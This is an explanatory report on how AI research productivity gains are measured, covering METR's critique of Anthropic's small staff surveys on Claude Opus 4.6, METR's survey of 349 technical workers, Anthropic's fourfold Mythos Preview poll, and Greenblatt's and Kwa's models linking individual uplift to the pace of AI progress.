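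The heading above the most important question was more leading. Anthropic wrote there that it wanted to understand the capabilities of an entry-level researcher "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months," so staff read the company's expectation before giving their own view. METR thought this could anchor them to low estimates and recommended more neutral wording. Anthropic could measure the effect by giving a random half of respondents a neutral version of the form.

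The same heading specified "modest" improvements to scaffolding and tools, but Anthropic left that word out of the risk report. The omission made the result sound stronger than it was, because an employee might doubt that modest changes would be enough but believe that a major effort would succeed. Scaffolding can make a large difference. In Anthropic's own test of low-level code, the experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's speedup.

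The small sample adds uncertainty about what the rest of the staff think. If 17% of Anthropic's researchers believed the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would contain none of them about one time in 20 (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). Anthropic did not choose its participants at random, so the real uncertainty is larger.

METR doubted that people can judge such matters accurately, citing its early-2025 trial, in which developers overestimated how much AI improved their productivity. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they overstated Opus 4.6's capabilities, which is the safer error for this purpose. However, estimating a productivity gain differs from predicting what a model could do with tools not yet built. METR was especially doubtful of such predictions when respondents had not used the model much, and some of the staff's experience was with versions earlier than the final one.

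### Gaps in the argument beyond the survey

Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in Anthropic's case, because the risk report covers automated research in any important field, including energy and cyberwarfare. Anthropic assessed only AI research and used it as an early proxy for the other fields. METR thought this was probably right, but wanted an explicit argument that AI research would be automated early, ideally with evidence comparing several fields, and suggested uplift trials as one source.

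A model could also speed up AI development dramatically without completely replacing anyone. METR gave the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyze the results while people decide only the overall direction of research. Every employee could then truthfully answer that the model was not a drop-in replacement for a researcher. METR therefore marked itself "uncertain" on whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low.

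### METR's verdict

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But it considered the evidence in the risk report inadequate to establish this, and wrote that it "would likely disagree" with the conclusion if that were the only evidence it had. Anthropic had privately given METR further information, including examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it. METR found this information meaningful but not sufficient.

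METR's conclusion depended on outside evidence: its own evaluations of the model, and months of use without any credible report that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. In its March review of a separate Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had likewise said that it would be less confident without several weeks of public use.

The evaluations had too few hard tasks to put a firm upper bound on the model's ability, so METR's conclusion relies heavily on the record of public use. That record is reassuring about Opus 4.6, but it did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model, and a developer won't have one when deciding whether the next model is safe to release. METR also limited its conclusion to Opus 4.6 and weaker models, excluding Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April.

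### Corrections and the terms of the review

METR wrote two versions of its review. The original assesses the risk report as Anthropic published it. The updated version assumes that Anthropic would make two corrections METR expected, stating that one respondent had never directly answered the question and adding the word "modest" to its description of the scaffolding improvements. METR advised readers to use the original.

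For later surveys, METR recommended asking more people and reporting what access respondents had to the model and for how long. It also suggested tracking indicators that might give earlier warning than staff opinions, such as Anthropic's spending on different parts of AI research and changes in algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency is how much computing power it takes to reach a given level of performance. Later in 2026, METR assessed research speed inside Anthropic more directly.

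METR reviewed the report under a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review, though it removed nothing, and could veto publication. METR was free throughout to say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders could at least have noticed if no review appeared. METR called the process a pilot and said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

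### The next staff survey

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview and reported the answers differently than it had for Opus 4.6. According to the passage quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, one person thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected that clarification would lower these numbers but published them anyway.

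The share of staff who considered a replacement possible or reasonably likely was 31% for Opus 4.6 (five of 16, counting first answers) and 28% for Mythos Preview (five of 18). The share barely changed even though Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes "a striking leap in scores on many evaluation benchmarks." Perhaps Mythos Preview had improved mostly in ways that didn't bring it closer to doing the whole job, or perhaps the staff had raised their standards as the models improved. With samples this small, chance could also have hidden a large change in opinion across the company.

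## METR's 2026 survey of 349 technical workers

Anthropic's surveys about Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each covered fewer than 20 of its own staff. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers more detailed questions about AI tools. The median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question, and had made them 3 times as fast. METR found tentative reasons to suspect that such answers are too high.

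### Who answered

The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years, using AI to program for 19 months, and using coding agents for seven months. Half regularly used Claude Code. About half lived in the United States and a quarter in Europe.

The 349 workers were a convenience sample, meaning people METR could easily reach. METR found most of them through GitHub, university and conference directories, X, and its staff and their professional contacts. It paid about 70% of the workers an average of $200 each, or roughly $49,000 in total.

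Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the selection effect could be large. Suppose AI doubles the output of half the people on a mailing list and does almost nothing for the other half. If 3% of the first group and 1% of the second reply, the response rate is 2%, and three quarters of the replies come from people whose output doubled. The median respondent then reports a doubling, even though half the list gained almost nothing, and emailing ten times as many people would not remove the bias. METR suspects that people who finish a survey like this may have thought unusually hard about the subject or hold unusual views. They could be sceptics as well as enthusiasts, so the direction of the bias is unknown.

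### Speed uplift and value uplift

Speed uplift is how much faster a person completes a given set of tasks with AI. Value uplift is how much more their whole output is worth with AI, allowing for changes in which tasks they do. METR defined value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable."

METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that isn't very important to the project. Suppose the dashboard takes four hours of a 40-hour week and would have taken 30 times as long by hand. (METR uses these figures for a small website.) If AI doesn't affect the other 36 hours, the week's work would have taken 36 + 4 × 30 = 156 hours without it, so the speed uplift is 156 / 40 = 3.9.

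Without AI, however, the researcher would not have spent three weeks on a dashboard. They would have spent the four hours on ordinary work. If the dashboard is worth six hours of ordinary work, AI has raised the value of the week from 40 hours of ordinary work to 42, a value uplift of 1.05.

The researcher's choices put limits on the value uplift. Building the dashboard with AI makes sense only if it is worth at least the four hours it takes, and building it by hand would have made sense if it were worth more than 120. The value uplift therefore lies between 40 / 40 = 1 and 156 / 40 = 3.9. METR gives the general rule as

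uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Old tasks are those a person would do if AI were unavailable, and new tasks are those they choose when they have it. Here the old tasks are 40 hours of ordinary work, which AI does not speed up. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) shows that the rule holds for people who divide their time to produce the most value, provided that doubling every kind of work doubles the total value. The rule can fail when people misjudge where AI helps them.

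Cunningham and Whitfill also show that the time saved on new tasks can overstate the gain in value by any factor. One of them started building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. The gain felt enormous because months of work now took minutes. But the same person had built almost no apps before, even when earlier tools had made it easier, which is evidence that the apps were never worth much. Cunningham and Whitfill think this partly explains why workers report feeling two to ten times as productive while economic growth stays modest.

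### What METR asked

METR asked one question about speed and three versions of a question about value, because people differ in which version they find intuitive and because METR could compare the answers.

| Value question, paraphrased | What it is meant to capture | Answer if AI has doubled the value |
|---|---|---|
| How many months would you have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's? | The gain in terms of your own time | 2 months |
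| How many copies of you, with the same skills but no AI, would your team have to hire to replace you? | The gain in terms of staff | 2, or more if the copies lose time coordinating |
| What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI? | The gain over a fixed period | One half |

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, points out that many questionnaires cannot distinguish a tool that makes no difference from one that slows people down. Someone asked whether they agree that AI makes them more productive can only disagree in either case. METR asked for numbers, so its respondents could report a slowdown by giving an answer below 1.

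The medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2, and the median for speed was 3. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figures, because it thought people were taking on low-value tasks that AI had made quick, but it was surprised that the gap was not larger. METR also has the impression that people commonly think in terms of speed. If some respondents did so when asked about value, the value medians partly measure speed and are therefore too high.

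For one of the value questions, METR also asked people to look back to March 2025 and ahead to March 2027. The median was 1.3 for 2025, 2 for 2026 and 2.5 for 2027. Everyone gave all three answers in one sitting, so the rise from 1.3 to 2 is the difference between a memory and a current impression.

METR notes that the 1.3 fits its early-2025 trial, in which developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, equivalent to working 1 / 0.76 ≈ 1.3 times as fast. However, those developers turned out to be slower with AI, so the agreement shows only that the two groups held similar beliefs. The median of 2 for March 2026 matches the doubling that Anthropic's staff reported for Opus 4.6, but both groups may have made the same mistake.

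### Consistency between answers

METR designed the fraction question so that the answer would be roughly 1 divided by the number of months, but the two sets of answers differed by a meaningful amount. Some of the difference may be legitimate. A person might need two months without AI to match last month's work, yet produce 70% of its value in the first month by doing the most important parts first. Those answers imply uplifts of 2 and 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.4, and both can be true. METR also expected people to name more copies than months, because teams lose time to coordination, but it didn't clearly find this, perhaps because few respondents thought about coordination.

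The value answers were moderately correlated across individuals, which is evidence against people having typed numbers at random. This evidence is weakened by the possibility that respondents guessed METR would compare their answers and made them match. The correlation is also not evidence that the beliefs are accurate. Someone who wrongly believes that AI has doubled their output will give consistent answers of two months, two copies and one half.

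To remove careless responses, METR gave respondents points for 15 warning signs. A respondent got three points for claiming more experience with AI agents than with AI tools of any kind, which is impossible. Working hours that added up to at least 150% of the available time earned one point, and at least 300% earned two. METR removed anyone with more than five points, which cut the sample from 359 to 349. Only about a third of respondents had no points, and impossible working hours were by far the most common problem.

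Some of the signs penalise unusual but possible opinions. For example, a person who thought that AI had quadrupled the value of their work in 2025, doubled it in 2026 and would add nothing in 2027 would get six points, two for each pair of dates, and METR would remove them from the sample. Removing ten people out of 359 has little practical effect, since it can move the median by at most five places in the ranking. According to METR, the choice of cutoff barely affected most of its main results, although the speed median was more sensitive and the forecast for 2027 rose somewhat under very strict filtering.

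### Salaries and tenfold claims

If AI really doubles the value of people's work, they should be reluctant to lose their AI tools. METR asked respondents what they would give up to keep those tools for a month, and the median answer was equivalent to 29% of their salary.

If people earned exactly what their work was worth, someone with a value uplift of 2, who would lose half their output without AI, would give up as much as 50% of their salary to keep it. For an uplift of 1.4, the figure is 1 − 1/1.4, or 29%. The median answer therefore happens to fit the lowest of the three value medians, but this means little, because employers get most of the benefit when employees produce more. METR also didn't know the respondents' salaries, so it had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate them from each person's employer and location. Some people said they would give up more than their entire estimated pay.

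Respondents did not have to pay anything, and people may also value AI for reasons other than output. For example, most developers in METR's early-2025 trial kept using Cursor, although AI had slowed the group down. METR considers the salary answers broadly consistent with the value answers, but weak evidence. In a future survey, it would like to give respondents a known chance of losing their AI tools for a month, so that their answers have consequences. It would also like to ask employers what they would pay, and workers how they value other useful tools, for comparison.

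METR also examined the seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. Two had used AI on work that METR could inspect publicly, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain, or at least that the enormously more valuable work was not publicly visible. It was suspicious of two others because their descriptions did not match its sense of what agents can do. One respondent seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity than in value. It had too little information about the remaining two.

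This is the only check that compares answers with actual work, but it covers two people. It suggests that extreme claims are unreliable, but seven people out of 349 have almost no influence on a median, and METR did not inspect the work of people who gave ordinary answers. METR knew what each person had claimed when it judged them, and it acknowledges that this kind of review leaves much room for researchers' biases. It also did not look for people who had underestimated their gains, so the check could only have made the answers look too high.

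### Why METR's own staff reported less

People who used AI more, had more experience with it or worked at startups reported larger gains in value. METR's employees reported the smallest gains of any group.

METR suggests several explanations for its staff's lower answers. Its staff know about the perception gap and may have lowered their answers to something closer to the truth, in which case everyone else's answers are probably too high. They may also have lowered them too far. Or AI may help less with their work, or they may have less freedom to switch to tasks where it would help most, so both groups' answers could be right. METR leans weakly towards the view that its staff corrected their answers in the right direction, but the survey results aren't enough to confirm this.

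The staff were not all light users of AI. METR (2026) had already found substantial time savings in the Claude Code transcripts of seven technical employees. Some of that work was worth little. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, describes colleagues using AI to diagram all the dependencies between a project's tasks, or to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. METR had also been writing about the difference between speed and value that spring, so its staff may have applied the distinction more strictly than other people did. Their speed answers would help to test this, because staff who were correcting for the perception gap should have reported low speed gains as well.

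Selection could also be part of the explanation. METR's employees and their contacts were far more likely to respond than the people it emailed. If AI enthusiasts are more likely than others to answer a survey about AI, they will be overrepresented in a group where 2% reply, and much less so in a group where most people reply.

### How far to discount the answers

It is tempting to correct the survey with the gap that Becker and colleagues found in early 2025, when developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20% and it had in fact added 19%. But that gap can be applied to the median speed uplift of 3 in at least three ways:

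- Working three times as fast means taking 67% less time. Subtracting the gap of 39 percentage points leaves a saving of 28%, or a speed uplift of 1.4.
- The developers thought they were 1.25 times as fast as without AI and were really 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing 3 by that factor gives 2.
- The difference between 1.25 and 0.84 is 0.41. Subtracting it from 3 gives 2.6.

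The trial gives no indication of which of these, if any, is right. All three concern speed, and METR has no comparable measurement of how wrong people are about value. Developers in the trial chose their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI, so they had little chance to switch to different work. By 2026, many people were using agents and choosing tasks that suited the agents. The survey also covered academics, founders and managers, whereas the trial involved 16 programmers working on code they knew extremely well.

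Errors in self-reports vary widely between settings. The freelancers in the 2022 Copilot experiment underestimated their gain, but the 2,691 people in the three studies in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) overestimated how much time and effort AI would save them on simple tasks such as arithmetic and spell-checking.

*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) suggests a possible source of the mistake. In this study of 1,237 people, simple tasks took about as long with AI as without it. Participants accurately forecast how long they would take without AI, but they expected to be much faster with AI than they were. They also reported that the work took less effort with AI, and people may mistake less effort for less time. METR's respondents, by contrast, had already done the work with AI and had to imagine doing it without.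 After a year or more of using AI daily, they may no longer have a good sense of how long the work takes without it, and their estimates could be too high or too low.

Self-reports may not even identify who benefits most. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes a study of 252 physicians with AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. Of these, 86.5% thought they were spending less time on documentation, but the savings they perceived were not associated overall with changes in their recorded times. The developers in METR's trial, by contrast, could partly tell which tasks AI would speed up. If METR's survey respondents were more like the physicians, differences between the survey's subgroups would be weak evidence of who benefits more.

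Surveys tend to produce higher figures than experiments. In the studies that *Vibe Coding* reviews, self-reported and vendor-reported gains are the highest and independent measurements the lowest, with about 70 percentage points between the extremes. METR points out that the most relevant experiments mostly date from 2024 or earlier, while the most relevant surveys date from 2025 or later. Some of the difference may therefore be real improvement in the tools. METR knew of only one study, its own early-2025 trial, that had combined a survey and a field experiment on the same people with the same measure of productivity. Repeating that with current tools would be the best way to find out how much to discount survey figures, but some people refused to work without AI in METR's late-2025 trial.

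METR concludes that averages as high as those it found are not implausible, but that people might give lower answers if they thought about the questions longer. How much this matters depends on how the survey is used. Kwa cites the average of about 2 as one reason to doubt that AI speeds up only trivial code. That argument requires only a substantial gain, not an accurate figure. The survey is not precise enough for a company whose safety threshold is a doubling of productivity, which would need to know whether the true figure was 1.5 or 2.5.

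### METR's advice to companies

In February 2026, METR was optimistic that careful survey questions, combined with studies of how people spend their time, could produce useful signals. After the survey, it still thought AI companies should run their own, because surveys are cheap and easy to run internally. It mainly recommends defining precisely what people are supposed to estimate, and asking about value. METR guesses that employees in Anthropic's earlier surveys overstated their gains because they compared how long their current tasks would take with and without AI, as in the dashboard example.

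METR also recommends asking managers, or staff who study productivity, how much more valuable AI has made employees' work. These managers and staff are closer to decisions about what AI tools are worth to the company, and might give more grounded and less biased answers than employees do about themselves.

Managers may also notice when one employee's use of AI takes up another's time. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reports a survey in which a company asked its staff how many hours their own coding agents had saved or lost them. The answers left out time spent dealing with colleagues' AI-generated material. Chen and Stratton found that agents lengthened code reviews, so a programmer could truthfully report a large gain even though the reviewer's extra work offset part of it. But managers may see much more code arriving without knowing whether anyone needed it, and may be reluctant to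 conclude that an expensive tool isn't worth the money.

METR advises companies to survey enough people, which rules out relying on samples of 16 or 18, though Anthropic had by then also polled 130 of its staff. Respondents complained that METR's own survey was tiring, so METR would make the next one shorter. Even a perfect estimate of value uplift would be only a proxy for how much AI is speeding up AI progress overall, which is what safety evaluators want to know. Employees' estimates of their own output may miss research that AI systems do by themselves, or gains from reorganising a whole company around AI.

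METR would like to ask the same questions inside the major AI companies, so that differences between their answers aren't just due to wording. It also wants to survey the same 349 people again. It could then compare their forecast of 2.5 for March 2027 with what they report at that time, although both figures would be self-reported.

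## Anthropic's fourfold productivity poll and the checks made on it

In March 2026, 130 people on Anthropic's research teams estimated how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. The typical answer was about four times as much. Anthropic's earlier polls had covered only 16 or 18 of its staff. Outsiders tried to check the fourfold figure against the pace of AI progress and the amount of code that Anthropic's engineers write.

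### One poll, two averages

Anthropic first reported the result in its April system card for Mythos Preview, where it gave a geometric mean "on the order of 4×." In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on the automation of AI development, put the median at around four. Both descriptions are therefore correct. The geometric mean of n answers is the nth root of their product:

G = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

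Anthropic described the answers as widely spread, but a few enormous claims can't explain the fourfold figure, because the median and the geometric mean roughly agree. If three people answer 2, 4 and 8, the median and the geometric mean are both 4, and the ordinary mean is 4.7. If the highest answer is 32 instead, the median stays at 4, but the geometric mean rises to 6.3 and the ordinary mean to 12.7.

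The poll asked employees to compare their output with Mythos Preview to their output without any AI, so it did not measure how much the model added over earlier ones. The 16 employees who judged Claude Opus 4.6 had reported a median of twice their unaided output. Going from twofold to fourfold would mean that Mythos Preview doubled output again, but the earlier group was different and much smaller, and Anthropic may have worded the question differently.

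Anthropic asked the 130 about their output "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless." It gave almost no details of the method in April, and added some later in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. That card also reported staff opinions on what Mythos Preview could do. According to thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, most did not expect it to become a full replacement for an entry-level engineer, and were almost evenly split on whether it would manage week-long ambiguous tasks.

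By June, Anthropic thought the true gain in March had been "somewhat lower" than fourfold. Many respondents might not have thought carefully about biases or exactly what the question meant, and METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic still considered the overall claim plausible.

### The survey of August 2025

Seven months before the poll, Anthropic's staff had reported a much smaller gain. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025, when its best models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive because of it. They recalled a gain of 20% a year earlier. Only 14% said Claude had more than doubled their productivity.

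Of the 132 respondents, 68 replied to posts on internal message channels. The other 64 replied to direct messages sent to 207 people in 20 teams, a response rate of 31%. Anthropic warned that people with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to reply. The answers were not anonymous, so employees may also have felt some pressure to praise their company's product.

Most respondents reported spending slightly less time on each kind of task and producing considerably more. Some spent much more time, often because they had to debug code written by Claude that they did not fully understand. Anthropic noted that merged pull requests per engineer had risen by 67% when its engineers adopted Claude Code. This roughly fits the reported 50%, although splitting work into more pull requests also raises the count.

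Respondents estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. That is about 16% of all their work (0.59 × 0.27). The reported 50% gain means the average person went from 1 unit of output to 1.5. If these shares refer to output, about 0.24 of the 1.5 units was work they would otherwise have skipped. Leaving that work out reduces the gain from 50% to 26%. The extra work presumably had some value, so if the reports were accurate, the real gain was between those figures.

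The March question covered only the usual kinds of projects, which should have removed some of this inflation, yet the answer was far higher than in the earlier survey. Better models probably explain much of the rise, but the two surveys also had different participants and questions.

### Why four times the output is not four times the progress

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that the fourfold gain in individual output with Mythos Preview raised the overall pace by a factor of less than two, mainly because researchers also need computing power to test promising ideas at scale. If the pace had also risen fourfold, the model would have been far above the threshold.

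Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five of them staff work and five of them waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the staff four times as fast, their part takes 1.25 weeks and the project takes 6.25, so it finishes only 1.6 times as fast. Even if the staff needed no time, the project would take five weeks. If faster researchers want to run more experiments on the same computers, the wait gets longer.

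By June, human code review had also become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and employees were producing far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company could pursue.

People also do some work only because AI makes it easy, so METR's survey of 349 technical workers measured speed and value separately. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but Anthropic cites it as work that would not have happened without Claude.

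Anthropic also followed up on several staff claims, from the first weeks of internal use, that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. It found that each contribution was real but smaller than, or different from, what staff had first thought. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. Like METR's check of tenfold claims, this check could only lower the estimate, and Anthropic acknowledged the bias.

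### Greenblatt's argument from the pace of progress

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, doubted the fourfold figure because of what it would imply. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he gave it a strict meaning. A "serial labor acceleration" of 4 means that Anthropic would be equally well off if it lost all its AI tools but its technical staff did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. He used this formula for the resulting speed of AI research:

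R = L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is the labor acceleration and C is the factor by which computing power for experiments grows. With L = 4 and no extra computing power, R is about 2.15. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to this kind of research and one third to larger training runs, which faster staff would not affect. Overall progress would therefore be ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or roughly 1.75, times as fast.

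That is close to Anthropic's threshold of two, and Greenblatt wrote that believing it would radically change his forecasts. His median estimate for when AI could automate coding would drop from four years away to about 1.3 years away, mostly because he would conclude that the models were already much more capable than he had thought.

His own estimate of the labor acceleration, which he called imprecise and held with low confidence, was 1.55. With that estimate, the same formula makes AI progress about 1.18 times as fast. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a similar figure for earlier models in a February podcast interview, guessing that coding models provided a total speedup of perhaps 15% to 20%. Amodei's guess is compatible with the doubling that staff had reported for Opus 4.6 if he meant the company's overall progress and they meant their own work.

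The exponents in Greenblatt's formula are also guesses. He considers labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, with the exponent for computing power making up the rest. The table applies his method to those values.

| Labor exponent | AI progress if L = 4 | L needed to double AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times as fast | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 times as fast | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times as fast | 3.7 |

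A true fourfold gain could therefore mean anything from a modest speedup to crossing the threshold. But Anthropic had written that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed, or about 40-fold. That would require a labor exponent of about 0.25 in Greenblatt's formula, which is below his whole range. He was very sceptical of Anthropic's estimate, if the company meant anything like labor acceleration, and asked it to publish its model or let outsiders review it.

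Greenblatt also disputed Anthropic's argument that any AI speedup behind Mythos Preview would have come from earlier models, and so would be evidence about those models and not the new one. He argued that if weaker models had already sped up research a great deal, a stronger one should speed it up even more.

Some commenters replied that bottlenecks could explain the gap. Most employees might be four times as fast while the few steps that AI had not improved held back the company as a whole. People who have just received a new model may also think of the tasks it has transformed before they notice what now takes up their day. Greenblatt agreed in general but doubted that this was the main reason the labor acceleration was lower. Others pointed out that a company can move people and money to its bottlenecks, which would weaken the effect over time.

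Another commenter suspected that no evidence for a fourfold gain would convince Greenblatt, who replied that he also relied on conversations with Anthropic employees and on his own use of the model. He thought that staff who had considered the question in detail would estimate an acceleration closer to 1.5 times than to 4. That evidence is private, and his figure is a personal judgment, like the employees' answers, though he defined what he was estimating more carefully.

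Greenblatt still considered surveys one of the best ways to assess uplift inside AI companies, especially for unreleased models, and wanted an outside organisation to question employees and managers. He cared less about an unbiased sample than about asking people who understood the different meanings of uplift. He welcomed the extra detail that Anthropic put in the Opus 4.7 card.

### Eight times as much code

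Anthropic's code records provide a check that doesn't depend on opinion. Its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2024, before coding agents. (The essay's introduction gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, but output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and then began to rise.) By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code.

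Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain," because counting lines of code measures quantity but not quality. It also said it doesn't reward people for writing more lines. Employees may still have other reasons to write unneeded code, such as enjoying the work.

The March poll should also be compared with the first-quarter figure for code output per person, not with the figure of eight. Output that quarter was about 5.8 times the old level, up from 2.5 times in the last quarter of 2025, so the employees' estimate of four was about two thirds of the increase in code. Someone who spends half the day on other things could easily write 5.8 times as much code without getting four times as much done.

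### Kwa's model of the eightfold increase

In July 2026, Kwa, the METR researcher who described colleagues' barely useful code, tried to work out what the eightfold increase implies for research. His model treats a researcher's time as divided between coding and everything else, such as planning experiments and talking to colleagues. AI speeds up only the coding, and the researcher then divides the day so as to produce the most value. The model has five quantities:

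- M is how many times as much code the researcher produces as before AI, here 8.
- g is how many times as much code the researcher produces in an hour of coding. Kwa writes it as gₙ.
- U is the researcher uplift, the factor by which the value of all the researcher's work increases. Like Greenblatt's L, it means that AI is worth as much as doing every activity U times as fast.
- β is the share of time spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of what people told him seemed reasonable.
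- σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other work. Near zero, the two are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without the other. At high values they are like butter and margarine.

Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution model. It gives the uplift as

U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

As coding gets faster, the best share of time to spend on it changes from β to

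s = β g^(σ−1) / U^(σ−1)

The increase in code is the speed per hour multiplied by the change in hours, g × s/β. Putting in the expression for s cancels β and leaves

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

When σ is 1, this reduces to M = g, so coding is eight times as fast and researchers still spend half their time on it. The formula for U divides by zero at σ = 1, but its limit there is g^β, which gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.83.

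When σ is 2, the uplift is U = (g + 1)/2. Setting g²/U equal to 8 gives g² = 4g + 4, so g is about 4.8 and U is about 2.9. Coding has sped up less than before, but researchers now spend 83% of their time on it, which brings their output of code back to eight times the old level. Kwa's results for a range of σ are:

| σ | Coding speedup g | Time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift U |
|---|---|---|---|
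| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes while the coding speedup ranges from about 4 times to more than 100 times. If extra code is of little use without other work (low σ), researchers spend less time coding, so only an enormous speedup can explain eight times the code, and it also frees most of their day for other work. If code can replace other work (high σ), they code nearly all day, and a modest speedup is enough. Kwa considers values of σ below 0.5 implausible, because they would mean that Anthropic's researchers now spend hardly any time coding. At σ = 0, researchers could never produce more than twice as much code, however fast coding became.

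This stability is partly luck. Near σ = 1, σ has almost no effect on the uplift when M is e², about 7.4, and the eightfold increase is close to that. For the 2.5-fold increase of late 2025, raising σ by one unit would change the uplift by about 12%, compared with 2% for the eightfold one.

The estimated uplift depends far more on β, the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa fixed β for simplicity and said a fuller analysis should vary it. With σ = 1, the uplift is 8^β, which is about 1.9 if researchers spent 30% of their time coding and about 4.3 if they spent 70%. It exceeds two only if they spent more than a third of their time coding.

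The model also gives a rough test of the March poll. With β = ½, σ = 1 and code at 5.8 times its old level, coding alone accounts for an uplift of √5.8, or 2.4. For a fourfold uplift, AI would also have had to make the rest of the researchers' work about 2.8 times as fast. That seems a large speedup for planning, discussion and interpreting results, since Anthropic had said that Mythos Preview still lacked research judgment and often failed to check its claims.

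### Objections to the model

Counting lines makes sense only if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and AI may take more lines to do the same thing. Kwa looked at ten developers in METR's early-2025 trial who had done tasks both with and without AI allowed. With AI allowed, their finished changes added about 1.83 times as many lines (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57), an estimate he calls sketchy. Dividing by it reduces an eightfold increase in code to about 4.4-fold.

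AI probably also helps most with unimportant code. In another version of the model, Kwa divided code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assumed a much smaller speedup for high-stakes work. If 70% of coding time had gone to low-stakes work before AI, that work would now be 13.8 times as fast and high-stakes coding 2.4 times as fast, giving an uplift of 2.39. Across the low-stakes shares he finds plausible, the uplift was between 2.33 and 2.66. Correcting for longer code as well lowered the range to between 1.84 and 2.08, so the two adjustments together cast doubt on the conclusion that uplift exceeds two.

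The model also depends on researchers dividing their time sensibly. If they write more code because it has become fun, the increase is weak evidence that the code is valuable. Readers of the post added that much of Anthropic's new code may be for products such as Claude Code. Writing that code can make sense for a company with customers but do little for AI research.

Kwa's post begins with a notice that others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, a co-author of METR's developer trials, agreed that AI could plausibly be doubling an individual researcher's output, but thought that Kwa had concluded too much from a single metric. In Rush's example, AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value. The eightfold increase in code is then 8 / (1.5 × 2), or about 2.7 times as much real code, and Kwa's simplest model gives an uplift of 1.6. That is almost the same as Greenblatt's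 estimate, though both numbers are guesses.

Rush was also more worried than Kwa about who the figure covers. Anthropic divides its total code by the number of people who have contributed any in the past twelve months. The result is a mean, so a few people running many agents could raise it a lot. Deng's study of METR's own transcripts found one such person among seven.

Kwa anticipated some of these doubts. AI was already writing most of the code at Anthropic by late 2025, yet output per person more than tripled over the next two quarters. The newest models were not much wordier than their predecessors, so longer code can't explain most of that rise. His estimate also excludes any help with work other than coding. If AI made that work even 1.3 times as fast, the uplift in the simplest model would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate was an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents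 alone.

This does not contradict Anthropic's claim that overall progress had sped up by a factor of less than two. Using Greenblatt's exponents, Kwa calculated that an uplift of 2.83 would make AI research 1.77 times as fast, and that doubling its speed would take an uplift of about 3.5. Greenblatt's own figure for doubling progress is 5.3, because he also counts the third of progress that comes from larger training runs. Kwa did not find this reassuring, because he estimated that AI would have to automate more than 90% of coding before Anthropic reached its threshold, and growing computing power would meanwhile speed up progress without counting towards that threshold.

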